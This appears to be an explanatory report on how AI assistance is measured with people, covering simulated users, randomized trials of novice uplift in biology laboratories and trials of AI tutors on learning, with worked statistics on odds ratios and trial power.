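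Their claim that people with GPT-4o outperform GPT-4o alone also depends on how they measured the model. They give its own score as 71%, which matches the weighted average of the letter-only scores in ChatBench. Its free-text average was 87%, which is higher than people scored with its help. This weakens the evidence that people and GPT-4o achieved more together than the model could alone, but it doesn't undermine the finding that people differ in their skill with AI, which comes from comparing people with each other.

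### Can simulated users replace people?

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so evaluators would like to use a language model as the user, but an ordinary model is unrealistic in that role. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, in which an AI system handles customer requests. The simulated customers were too cooperative, too similar to one another and rarely vague or frustrated, so the system succeeded more often with them than with real people.

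Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that simulated shoppers made AI systems look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. Success rates also varied by up to 9 points depending on which model simulated the shopper. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of African American and Indian English, so an evaluator who relied on it could overlook problems that mainly affect those users.

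Simulated users match real users' accuracy more closely when the simulator is trained on real conversations. Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the conversations about 60% of their questions and then had it play the user on the rest. The correlation between simulated and real accuracy per question rose from 0.41 to 0.63 for users of GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.65 for users of Llama. Before training, the simulated users had made too few mistakes. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes another project that trained user models on real conversations, where AI assistants also performed substantially worse with the more realistic users.

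The improvement looks smaller when the trained simulator is compared with the free-text test, which needs no simulated user. On the same held-out questions, the free-text test's scores had a correlation with people's results of 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Llama. For Llama, the trained simulator was therefore hardly better at predicting which questions people would get right, although its average error was somewhat smaller (17 points instead of 20).

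The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because the simulator had learned from people talking to the same two models and only the questions were new. An evaluator usually needs a forecast for a model that nobody has used yet, and people may write to that model differently or trust it more. A simulator can also reproduce typical behaviour but miss unusual users, which is why *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares the whole range of behaviour instead of single replies.

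For now, simulated users are most useful for finding obvious faults before a trial, such as a tutor that never asks which variables are in the student's regression. An evaluator who wants to publish an assisted score still has to recruit people. The evaluator could also measure how far off the simulator's forecasts are by having a modest number of these people talk to the new model about a random sample of the questions.

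## How is the gain over a textbook or web search measured?

Evaluators measure a model's uplift over a textbook or web search by running trials with a control group that doesn't have the model. The method comes from medicine, but it is much harder to stop a control group from using a chatbot than from taking an experimental drug.

Some of the most detailed public trials are in biology, because governments and AI developers worry that models could give untrained people dangerous skills. These trials are also evidence of how much models help beginners who want to learn laboratory work for ordinary reasons.

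### Who takes part, and who gets the model

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by the research nonprofit Active Site. In the summer of 2025, 153 people spent eight weeks trying to complete five tasks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. One group could use the web, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

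Participants counted as novices if they had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The rule didn't limit what they knew about biology, and half studied a biology-related subject. A novice in biology may also be an expert in using AI, or the reverse. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run such trials. One interviewee expected little uplift for someone who had never used a chatbot, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. Active Site gave all participants four hours of training in using models before dividing them into groups.

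Participants are assigned to groups at random because, if they could choose, the keenest and perhaps most able might all choose the model. Random assignment leaves only chance differences, which the statistical analysis can allow for. In Active Site's trial, an independent statistician used a public source of random numbers and fixed the time of the draw in advance, so nobody could repeat the draw until the groups looked favourable. Of the 153 participants, 25 dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as not having finished. Leaving them out could have favoured whichever group lost more of its struggling members.

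The uplift a study measures depends on its time limit. If a task takes two hours with a model and four without, a three-hour limit makes the model look essential, while a full day makes it look useless. Researchers can avoid this by recording whether and when each person succeeds.

Graders who know which participants used a model may mark them differently. At Active Site, participants handed in samples under code names, and two couriers mixed the groups' samples before anyone assessed them. The participants themselves knew whether they had a chatbot, which may have affected their confidence or effort. Such an effect distorts an estimate of the model's technical ability, but it is less of a problem when estimating how useful the model is in practice, because people outside a trial also know that they are using AI.

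The researchers also have to choose their main outcome in advance, because with enough outcomes, one will probably favour the model by chance. Active Site publicly registered its main outcome, completion of all three "core" tasks, before the participants started. It later lowered the pass mark for one task, but before learning which results came from which group.

### Nothing, a textbook or the open web

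Suppose the teacher in the invented regression trial adds two more control groups. With Model A, 84% of students still get the card-debt question right.

| What the control group may use | Control score (invented) | Uplift from Model A | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% | 49 points | Is the model better than no help? |
| The textbook chapter | 62% | 22 points | Is it better than a good explanation the student already has? |
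| The open web | 70% | 14 points | Is it better than what the student could find alone? |

The first comparison makes the model look best, but it is the least relevant to most students, who have at least a book or a phone. The order of the other two could easily be reversed, because students on the web still have to find the right page.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. The group with models did better than the group with only the web on seven sets. For the eighth, the researchers gave both groups the key published paper, and the web group scored 58% while the model group scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues think the paper removed the need to search the literature, where a model could have helped. But the paper may not be the whole explanation, because the researchers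 had also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, and the models refused some requests.

Web search is no longer one clear alternative, because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. Zhang and colleagues told the control group to use a search page without these answers. Active Site blocked AI tools on the laptops it provided and on the network. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, one way to define such a control group is to allow only "2023 level online resources". Excluding AI makes the comparison cleaner, but the result is the gain over web search as it used to be. Someone whose search engine already answers with AI would probably gain less from also using a chatbot. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed therefore want researchers to state which tool or routine the model is supposed to replace.

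Control participants can also cheat by using a model. Suppose 20% of people would succeed without a model and 40% with one. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses a model, the group's success rate rises to 25%, and the measured uplift falls from 20 points to 15. In Active Site's exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the web group admitted to occasionally using AI, and leaving them out didn't change any conclusion. Some practitioners suggest an amnesty after a trial, so that participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay.

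### Zhang and colleagues' written tasks

Ten of the 57 participants in Zhang and colleagues' trial had no scientific background. Over two months, they answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with and without models. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and most did a single longer task, either with or without models. The longest tasks had a 13-hour limit. Overall, accuracy was about 5% with the web and over 17% with models.

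The paper's summary describes the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but 17% is only 3.4 times 5%. The figure of 4.16 is an **odds ratio**. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds without models = 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053

odds with models = 0.17 / 0.83 = 0.205

The second figure is about 3.9 times the first, and rounding in the two percentages can account for the remaining difference from 4.16. Odds ratios are convenient in statistical models, but readers often mistake them for ratios of success rates. The two are close when success is rare but diverge as it becomes more common. If half the control group had succeeded, an odds ratio of 4.16 would have meant that 81% of the other group succeeded, a success rate only 1.6 times as high.

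The confidence interval, from 2.63 to 6.87, is also for the odds ratio. Given the control group's accuracy of 5%, it corresponds to an accuracy between 12% and 27% for novices with models. Even the lower figure is more than double the control group's, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The novices with models still got more than four in five answers wrong. Many questions required every correct statement in a list, so one mistake could lose the point.

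The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, while novices using them scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, the figures were 61% and 42%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. But a few participants had found questions from that test online, and the researchers stopped using it early, so this is weak evidence that the novices improved on the models.

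Novices with models also scored higher than specialists on three of the four tests with an expert baseline. On a virology test, for example, the novices scored 28% and the specialists 22%. The specialists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use AI, so the result doesn't show that a novice with a model would outscore a specialist with one.

The results may not apply to typical beginners. Some participants had experience testing models and writing prompts, and all the answers from people without a scientific background came from ten participants. Those ten also alternated between conditions by a fixed rule, and something they learned from a model could have helped them on a later task without one.

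### A laboratory pilot with ten people

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States that tested people on laboratory work rather than on questions about it. Ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a common three-day biology task. Five used the web, and the other five used both the web and ChatGPT o1. One person in the web group and three in the ChatGPT group completed the task on the first attempt.

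This apparently large gain could easily be due to chance. Suppose the model made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded in either group. Dividing the ten at random would still put at least three of those four in the model group 26% of the time. After a second attempt, the reported totals were three of five with the web and four of five with the model. The web group's total may be too high, because the text mentions only one additional success, which would make two. The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, so neither group worked entirely without an expert.

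Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such trials should concentrate on detailed observation, because laboratory work varies too much for conventional statistical tests. Their observations support part of this argument. While they were preparing the trial, an earlier version of ChatGPT with voice and video often told people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. A score would not have revealed that problem. But observation can't show whether a model raises the success rate by a tenth or doubles it. Measuring that requires a trial with many more people.

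### The power of a trial with 153 people

In Active Site's trial, 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 with only the web (6.6%) completed the core tasks. If two more people with models had succeeded, the model group would have had the higher completion rate.

The **statistical power** of a trial is the chance that it detects a real effect of a given size. Suppose models actually double the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about:

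n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.066 and p₂ is 0.132. The value 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The result is about 317 people per group, roughly four times as many as Active Site had. Active Site used a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement and would need about 250 per group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, which would raise the 317 to about 540.

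Active Site had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% with the web and 40.4% with models. About 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the web group's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which is slightly less than a doubling of the rate.

The trial therefore doesn't prove that models didn't help. The 95% interval runs from about a quarter of the web group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate, so a real effect is still possible.

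But the result does count against the large effect many experts had expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the result before it was known. The median forecasts were that 12% of people would finish with the web and 27% with models. Virologists were the furthest off, with forecasts of 30% and 40%. If 27% of people with models could have finished, a trial of this size would have had a more than 90% chance of detecting the difference from 6.6%.

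### Progress short of the finish

Only nine people completed the whole sequence, so the separate tasks contain more information. These are the success rates in Active Site's own summary:

| Task | Web only | Web and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Final core task | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |

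The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells. People with models succeeded more often and about six days earlier, though the difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was significant, at 80% against 63%. But people were randomly assigned before their attendance was known, so those who kept attending may have differed between the groups. The trial was small even for this result, because reliably detecting a rise from 55% to 69% would take about 200 people per group.

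When Hong and colleagues split the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the model group completed the step in 21 cases. The steps aren't independent, since someone who never starts a task also misses every later step, so this is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Still, it suggests that models helped people start tasks and get further through them. A combined analysis of all the tasks estimated that models would make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The researchers chose that analysis after they knew how few people had finished, so the estimate is more a reason to run another trial than a result to rely on.

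Over the eight weeks, participants without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those with models came to find them less helpful. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource, ahead of any single model.

### Wrong advice or unpractised hands?

Many people attributed the disappointing result to tacit knowledge, which is skill that people pick up through practice and can't easily put into words. A model can describe how healthy cells look, but a beginner may still not recognise them. The popularity of YouTube fits this explanation, since a video can show what a text has to describe.

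At first, the results for DNA assembly also seemed to support it. Of the 77 people in the model group, 60 requested materials, and Active Site recorded 56 of them as requesting the right ones. Only 12 then succeeded. Most people seemed to have known what to do but lacked the skill to do it.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026 by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a fourth co-author, gave a different account. The team, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, went through the laboratory notebooks and the conversations with the models. Many of the 56 participants had requested several options at once, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination and another 4 used the wrong method. That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked, so the success rate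 at the practical stage may have been as high as 41% (12 out of 29) rather than 21% (12 out of 56).

Choosing the components was a computer task that required no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice at such points and handled poorly written prompts badly. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

Of the 48 people who requested materials but failed, 31 had a plan that couldn't succeed and 17 had a workable one. Bad plans were therefore the more common obstacle in this task, but a lack of practical skill could still explain about a third of the failures. The true share may be higher, because some of the 31 would probably have failed even with the right plan. The 29 people who chose a workable plan may also have been more careful or more able than the rest, so their 41% success rate may overstate how well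 the whole group would have done with such a plan.

The pattern across tasks also fits the reanalysis quite well. Growing cells depends heavily on practical judgement, and specialists had expected novices to struggle with it. Yet more than half of the web group succeeded, and the models seemed to help most with this task. The models didn't help with DNA assembly, where novices could work out a crucial step on a screen. If practical skill were the only obstacle, we would expect roughly the opposite.

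Wrong advice is a better explanation for the models' small benefit than for the difficulty of the task. The web group also had to choose the components, without any advice from a model, and only 18% of its members succeeded. Better advice could raise the success rate with models well above 18%, but the evidence that newer models give better advice doesn't show what novices would do with it. They would still have to ask a good enough question, recognise the important part of the reply and carry it out, and people often fail at one of these steps even when the model can give correct advice.

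### How long a result holds

Active Site's participants started in June 2025 with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available to them in August, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. One of the trial's authors wrote in a METR post (2026) that four leading models were released while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Many users had already replaced the models it tested by the time the paper appeared in February 2026.

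A model can also change without getting a new name. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that what was supposedly the same model had begun to refuse more requests. If everyone in the model group gets such a change at the same time, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If some people get it earlier than others, members of the same group receive different help. A developer could keep one version available until the trial ends, although the public may be using another by then.

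*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore proposes that researchers state the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the alternative and the period for each result. Active Site's main result would then be hard to mistake for a statement about AI in general. It would read roughly like this: among 153 novices in one laboratory, eight weeks of access to mid-2025 models multiplied the completion rate by 0.79 (interval 0.24 to 2.62), compared with web access without AI.

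Positive results probably stay valid longer than negative ones. If novices gained a lot from a model in 2025, they would probably gain at least as much from a better one, unless it refused more of their questions. A failure to find uplift in 2025 is much weaker evidence about 2026. After seeing the result, the forecasters nevertheless expected little change. Their median forecast for the model group was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. They made these forecasts before the reanalysis, which gives some reason to think the forecasts are too low.

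The control group's result can stay useful for longer. Before the trial, experts disagreed about how many novices could do the work at all, and the 6.6% figure gives the next researchers a better basis for deciding how many people to recruit. They will still need a new control group, because later participants may differ and the web changes.

The METR post suggests running a large trial about every six months and using benchmarks to track models between trials. Repeated trials could also show how closely gains in benchmark scores correlate with gains in what novices achieve. Most of the costs are fixed, so testing an extra model in the same trial would be fairly cheap.

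Finding a control group may become the harder problem. In METR's second trial with programmers, many participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and METR expects this to get worse as models improve. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* describes an alternative in which one group uses a model and the other uses its successor. Nobody has to work without AI, but the comparison measures only what the newer model adds. Researchers could add up the gains from several generations to estimate the total gain over a textbook or the web, but the uncertainty would grow with each step. If each of four independent trials had a margin of error of 6 points, the margin on the total would be 12 points (6 × √4).

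## Do learners know more once the model is taken away?

In most of the trials so far, people still had the model when they answered, but students usually don't have it in an exam. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) argues for judging a learning assistant by what students can do without it.

### Why practice scores are misleading

How well people do while practising can differ a lot from how well they do later without help. In May and June 2025, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi ran a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools, who used Eedi's online mathematics platform (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). Pupils who got a question wrong either read a pre-written hint or chatted with a tutor, and then tried the same question again. They got 91.2% of these second attempts right with a human tutor and 65.4% after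 a hint, a gap of about 26 points. On the first question of the next topic, the gap was less than 5 points (60.7% against 56.2%).

A student can answer correctly during practice because they understand the material, because a hint gave the answer away, or because they read an explanation a minute ago. The amount of practice isn't a reliable sign of learning either. Northcutt and colleagues cite earlier research in which students used hints to get through exercises without doing the intended reasoning, and in which extra problems didn't necessarily improve retention.

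Researchers measure retained learning as in the invented regression trial. They randomly assign learners to practise with or without the model, then give everyone the same test without it. Ideally, every group practises for the same length of time. Some researchers test people again days or weeks later, because one group may forget faster than the other.

Comparing each student's scores before and after tutoring can overstate its effect, because people often do better on a second test anyway. In StudentBench, a control group reviewed its mistakes on a first test, watched unrelated videos for an hour and then scored 7.8 percentage points higher on a second test with different questions. Students with AI tutors gained about 14 points, so only about 6 points came from the tutoring.

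### Better work without more knowledge

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested 573 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) on data-science tasks outside their usual skills. One group had 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT (running GPT-4) and could use it for the tasks. The control group had the same amount of training in public resources such as Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Each consultant attempted two of three 90-minute tasks, none of which ChatGPT could solve by itself.

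The ChatGPT group scored 49 percentage points higher than the control group on the coding task, 20 points higher on the statistics task and 17 points higher on the prediction task. In coding and statistics, members of this group who already had some coding skills matched BCG's data scientists, who worked without AI. Everyone then answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT, and the ChatGPT group did no better than the control group.

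The control group had also spent up to three hours on such tasks, so the consultants with ChatGPT may have learned something. But they had no detectable lead in knowledge, even though their work was much better. They were also worse than the control group at predicting which problems ChatGPT could solve, which they would need to know to decide when to check its work. A weakness of the trial is that only 487 of its 986 consultants submitted work for these tasks, so the groups may have become less alike than they were after random assignment.

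*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Turkish high schools which found that students could even end up knowing less. Nearly a thousand students practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions over a semester. Some used GPT Base, which worked like the standard ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which also ran on GPT-4 but gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. The control group practised without AI.

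During practice, the GPT Base group's grades were 48% higher than the control group's, and the GPT Tutor group's were 127% higher. On an exam without AI, the GPT Base group's grades were 17% lower than the control group's, while the GPT Tutor group largely avoided this loss. These percentages are relative to the control group's grades, so if the control group had averaged 30% on the exam, the GPT Base group would have averaged 25%.

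*On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) warns against interpreting the GPT Tutor result as a learning gain. Students with the guarded tutor scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice, but that advantage didn't carry over to the exam.

### Programmers learning a new library

Anthropic's trial shows in more detail how such a loss can happen. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Immediately afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

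PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* gives the average quiz scores as 50% with AI and 67% without. Shen and Tamkin also report the difference as 4.15 of the quiz's 27 points, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing their requests. The group without AI scored higher on the quiz even though 4 of its 26 members ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished both.

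The most likely reason is that people without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. The gap between the groups was largest on questions about finding errors in code and smallest on questions about reading it.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had worked. Twelve mostly relied on the assistant to write or repair the code, and averaged about 33%. The other twelve asked about concepts, or asked for explanations along with the code or after it, and averaged about 69%, slightly above the control group. Four people who repeatedly had the assistant find or check for errors scored lowest, at 24%, and were also the slowest.

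These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result, because the programmers chose how to use the assistant. The more able or curious ones may have asked more about concepts and might have scored well anyway. The highest average, 86%, comes from only two people.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping the control group from using AI. In two pilot studies, about 35% and 25% of that group used it anyway. For the later studies, they recruited people through another platform and checked the screen recordings.

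### Trials in which students learned more

KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes a trial that Gregory Kestin and colleagues ran in autumn 2023 with fewer than 200 students. Each student learned one topic with an AI tutor in their dormitory and another in class. This crossover design keeps a few unusually strong students from skewing the result towards one method. Students took short tests before and after each lesson. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time.

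The tutor ran on ChatGPT, but Kestin's team had given it the correct solutions. It had instructions to keep its replies short, reveal one step at a time and encourage students to try the problem first. The students in class also had good teaching, since they worked on problems together and got feedback from the lecturer. The students with the tutor worked alone, so the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the model rather than from working alone. Students took the tests straight after the lessons. Kestin later saw promising signs that the tutor helped with homework on basic problems, but not on advanced ones.

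The British trial on Eedi also had a group in which Google's LearnLM, a model with extra training for teaching, drafted messages and a human tutor checked each one before the pupil saw it. The tutors sent 76.4% of the drafts unchanged or almost unchanged. Pupils in this group answered 66.2% of the first questions on the next topic correctly, compared with 60.7% for those with a human tutor alone. The 95% interval for this 5.5-point difference runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points, so the LearnLM group may have done no better.

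The result also applies only to LearnLM supervised by tutors. The tutors changed the pace in 44.3% of their edits, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience. Without the tutors, more pupils might have given up. Eedi's *Launched* announces a larger follow-up with 1,525 students in ten schools over 12 weeks.

A trial of ordinary ChatGPT found gains too. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. All had a short introductory text and could search the web, and one group could also use AI. On an unaided test straight afterwards, the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points above the control group's 56.3%. A week later, it was 3.9 points above the control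 group's 50.0%.

The first test had only five questions, so the 7.2-point gain is about a third of a question per student. But about 30% of the students who could use AI didn't. If the whole effect came from those who did, their average gain was about 10 points (7.2 / 0.7).

The lead after a week is less certain. Contractor and Reyes estimate it at 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how much students' scores vary. With 211 people split about evenly into two groups, the margin of error is about 0.27 standard deviations before adjusting for what the students already knew. The AI group also wrote better essays without AI a week later, by 0.24 standard deviations, which makes a real effect more plausible.

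As in Anthropic's trial, the results varied with how people used the model. Students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in better essays on the day, but had lost that advantage a week later. But they were only 9% of the AI users, probably about seven people.

A more recent trial tested an AI tutor called Medly on pupils preparing for GCSE science exams, which most pupils in England take at 16. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports an average of 13.95 marks in the Medly group and 11.39 in the control group, which revised as usual. Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, 285 didn't take the second. The control group lost 33.2% of its pupils and the Medly group 27.7%. The result overstates Medly's benefit if the missing control pupils were mostly strong ones who saw no point in a second test, and understates it if they were mostly weak ones.

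### Fifty-two studies out of 1,686 papers

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University published a review of research on AI in education. Only 52 of the 1,686 papers in their collection had a design strong enough to show cause and effect. Of the 868 papers added since their previous review, 201 had a randomised or similar design, and 32 met the full standard. The true number of good studies is probably higher than 52, because a language model did part of the screening and the count doesn't include the trials by Wiles, Kestin, or Shen and Tamkin.

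Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help students when they use it to understand material than when they have it do their work. Barcaui (2025) had 85 Brazilian business students prepare a presentation, some with ChatGPT and the rest with other resources. In a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group scored lower. That group had spent 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 hours for the others, so they may have learned less because they studied less. For a teacher, that is still a drawback of using ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that an hour with ChatGPT teaches less than an hour without it. Contractor and Reyes's trial is a better test of this because everyone had the same time limit.

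The review also describes a study of 3.2 million answers on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) compared problems that students could easily paste into a chatbot with problems about graphs, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time practising the easily pasted problems. When they later answered problems of that kind under supervision, their odds of being right fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. The researchers didn't assign anyone to use AI and couldn't see who did, but the study suggests that the harm isn't limited to short experiments.

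Using AI for explanation and practice has produced mixed results. In a trial with 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone by Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI (2026), teachers used an AI tool in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks, and scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with the usual lessons. But in a trial with 6,997 American pupils, Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) added an AI tutor to an online mathematics programme and found no overall improvement on a delayed test. The tutor slowed the pupils down, so they completed fewer questions. An explanation improves learning only if it teaches a pupil more than the practice it replaces.

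### Why the results differ

The following table compares the main trials. The results are for the AI group relative to the comparison group.

| Trial | Help from the AI | Comparison group | Unaided test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiles and colleagues | ordinary ChatGPT | Stack Overflow and similar resources | after the tasks | no detectable gain |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | ordinary chat, answers included | practice without AI | after practice | 17% lower |
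| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | hints instead of solutions | practice without AI | after practice | little or no loss |
| Shen and Tamkin | complete code on request | the same tasks without AI | at once | 15 to 17 points lower |
| Kestin's tutor, from KQED | one step at a time | active class | at once | more than twice the gain |
| The LearnLM Team | guiding questions, checked by a tutor | human tutor alone | next topic | 5.5 points higher, uncertain |
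| Contractor and Reyes | ordinary ChatGPT | reading and web search | at once and after a week | 7.2 and 3.9 points higher |
| Northcutt and colleagues | teaching rather than ready answers | unrelated videos | at once | about 6 points higher |

Withholding the answer seems to have protected the Turkish students, but it isn't always necessary. Contractor and Reyes found gains with a chatbot that withheld nothing. In another trial from the Stanford review, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5. Those who immediately received the answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. Walker and colleagues point out that teachers wrote the Turkish tutor's guidance, while the model wrote the hints in Cao's trial. Whether withholding the answer helps may depend on the quality of the hints and explanations.

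The instructions may also explain part of the difference between the two trials. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and the students' pay depended partly on how well they did. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as quickly as possible and paid everyone $150. People who want to finish quickly have little reason to ask for an explanation once the code works. But the subject could matter too, since programmers learn much of their craft by fixing mistakes. No one has compared the two sets of instructions directly.

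StudentBench had no group that spent the hour on practice problems alone, so some of its 6-point gain may have come from practice that a book of exercises could have provided. The trials by Bastani and by Shen and Tamkin had control groups that practised, and those groups did at least as well as the AI users.

For someone choosing between a model and a textbook, the most relevant trials in the Stanford review are those with a textbook group. Heldreth and colleagues (2026) found that 58 American high school students learned more from an AI-based version of a textbook chapter than from an ordinary digital one, and were still ahead three to seven days later. But the AI version also added quizzes and feedback, which a publisher could add without a chatbot. Taneja and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots based on a textbook with a tool that only searched it. Students using a chatbot that showed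 text and pictures scored no higher than those using the search tool, although they found the chatbot easier and more engaging. In an English trial with 344 pupils, Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) found that taking notes on a text helped pupils understand and remember it better than discussing it with a chatbot did. The pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped them more.

The delay before the test could also change the result, but few researchers have waited long enough to find out. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, the AI group's lead had fallen by almost half after a week. Barcaui waited 45 days, the longest delay among the trials described here. Walker and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet shown whether AI produces lasting gains.

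### Changing the model but not the teaching

The invented Models A and B from the regression trial differed both in how often they were right and in how they taught, so the results couldn't have shown which difference mattered. To find out whether a stronger model teaches better, researchers have to change the model and keep the teaching instructions the same.

StudentBench did this in the summer of 2026. Northcutt and colleagues at the company Handshake AI recruited 2,383 people, mostly students, to prepare for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. Each person took a test in mathematics or verbal reasoning, spent an hour with a tutor and then took a second test. In each subject, all the AI tutors received the same short instructions for planning the lesson and talking to the student. The students didn't know which model they had.

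| Tutor | Average gain in points | Cost per session |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, highest reasoning setting | 16.0 | – |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 15.7 | $21.24 |
| Human tutor | 14.9 | $75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 13.6 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.1 | $0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, reasoning off | 13.0 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.6 | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 12.1 | – |
| No tutor | 7.8 | – |

These are nine of the fourteen groups, and the cost of human tutoring is a typical market rate. The best of the 12 AI tutors was 3.9 points ahead of the worst. Chance alone would produce a gap of about that size on average if all 12 were equally good, because each tutor's average has a standard error of about 1.2 points (3.26 × 1.2 ≈ 3.9). The researchers' own test also found no detectable difference among the tutors (p = 0.755), meaning that equally good tutors would show differences at least this large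 about three times in four.

A more capable model therefore didn't produce a clear advantage, and a cheap downloadable one came close to the human tutors. Averaged over all the AI tutors, learners gained 0.58 points less than they did with human tutors (90% interval for AI minus human, −2.18 to 1.03). This comparison depends on only nine human tutors per subject. The two kinds of tutoring met the researchers' standard for equivalence in mathematics but not in verbal reasoning.

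However, the trial can't show whether a high expert-level score matters. GRE mathematics goes no further than a second high school algebra course, so a model doesn't need specialist knowledge to teach it. A weak model might do much worse in university physics, where its explanations would more often be wrong. The trial also didn't include the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

A stronger model can also be slower to reply, which can partly cancel its advantages. GPT-5.5 Pro typically took 31 seconds to reply, compared with 1.9 seconds for GPT-5.4 mini. In mathematics, students who got faster replies sent more messages, those who sent more messages solved more practice problems, and those who solved more problems gained more. These are only correlations, but a student who waits half a minute for each reply has less time to practise.

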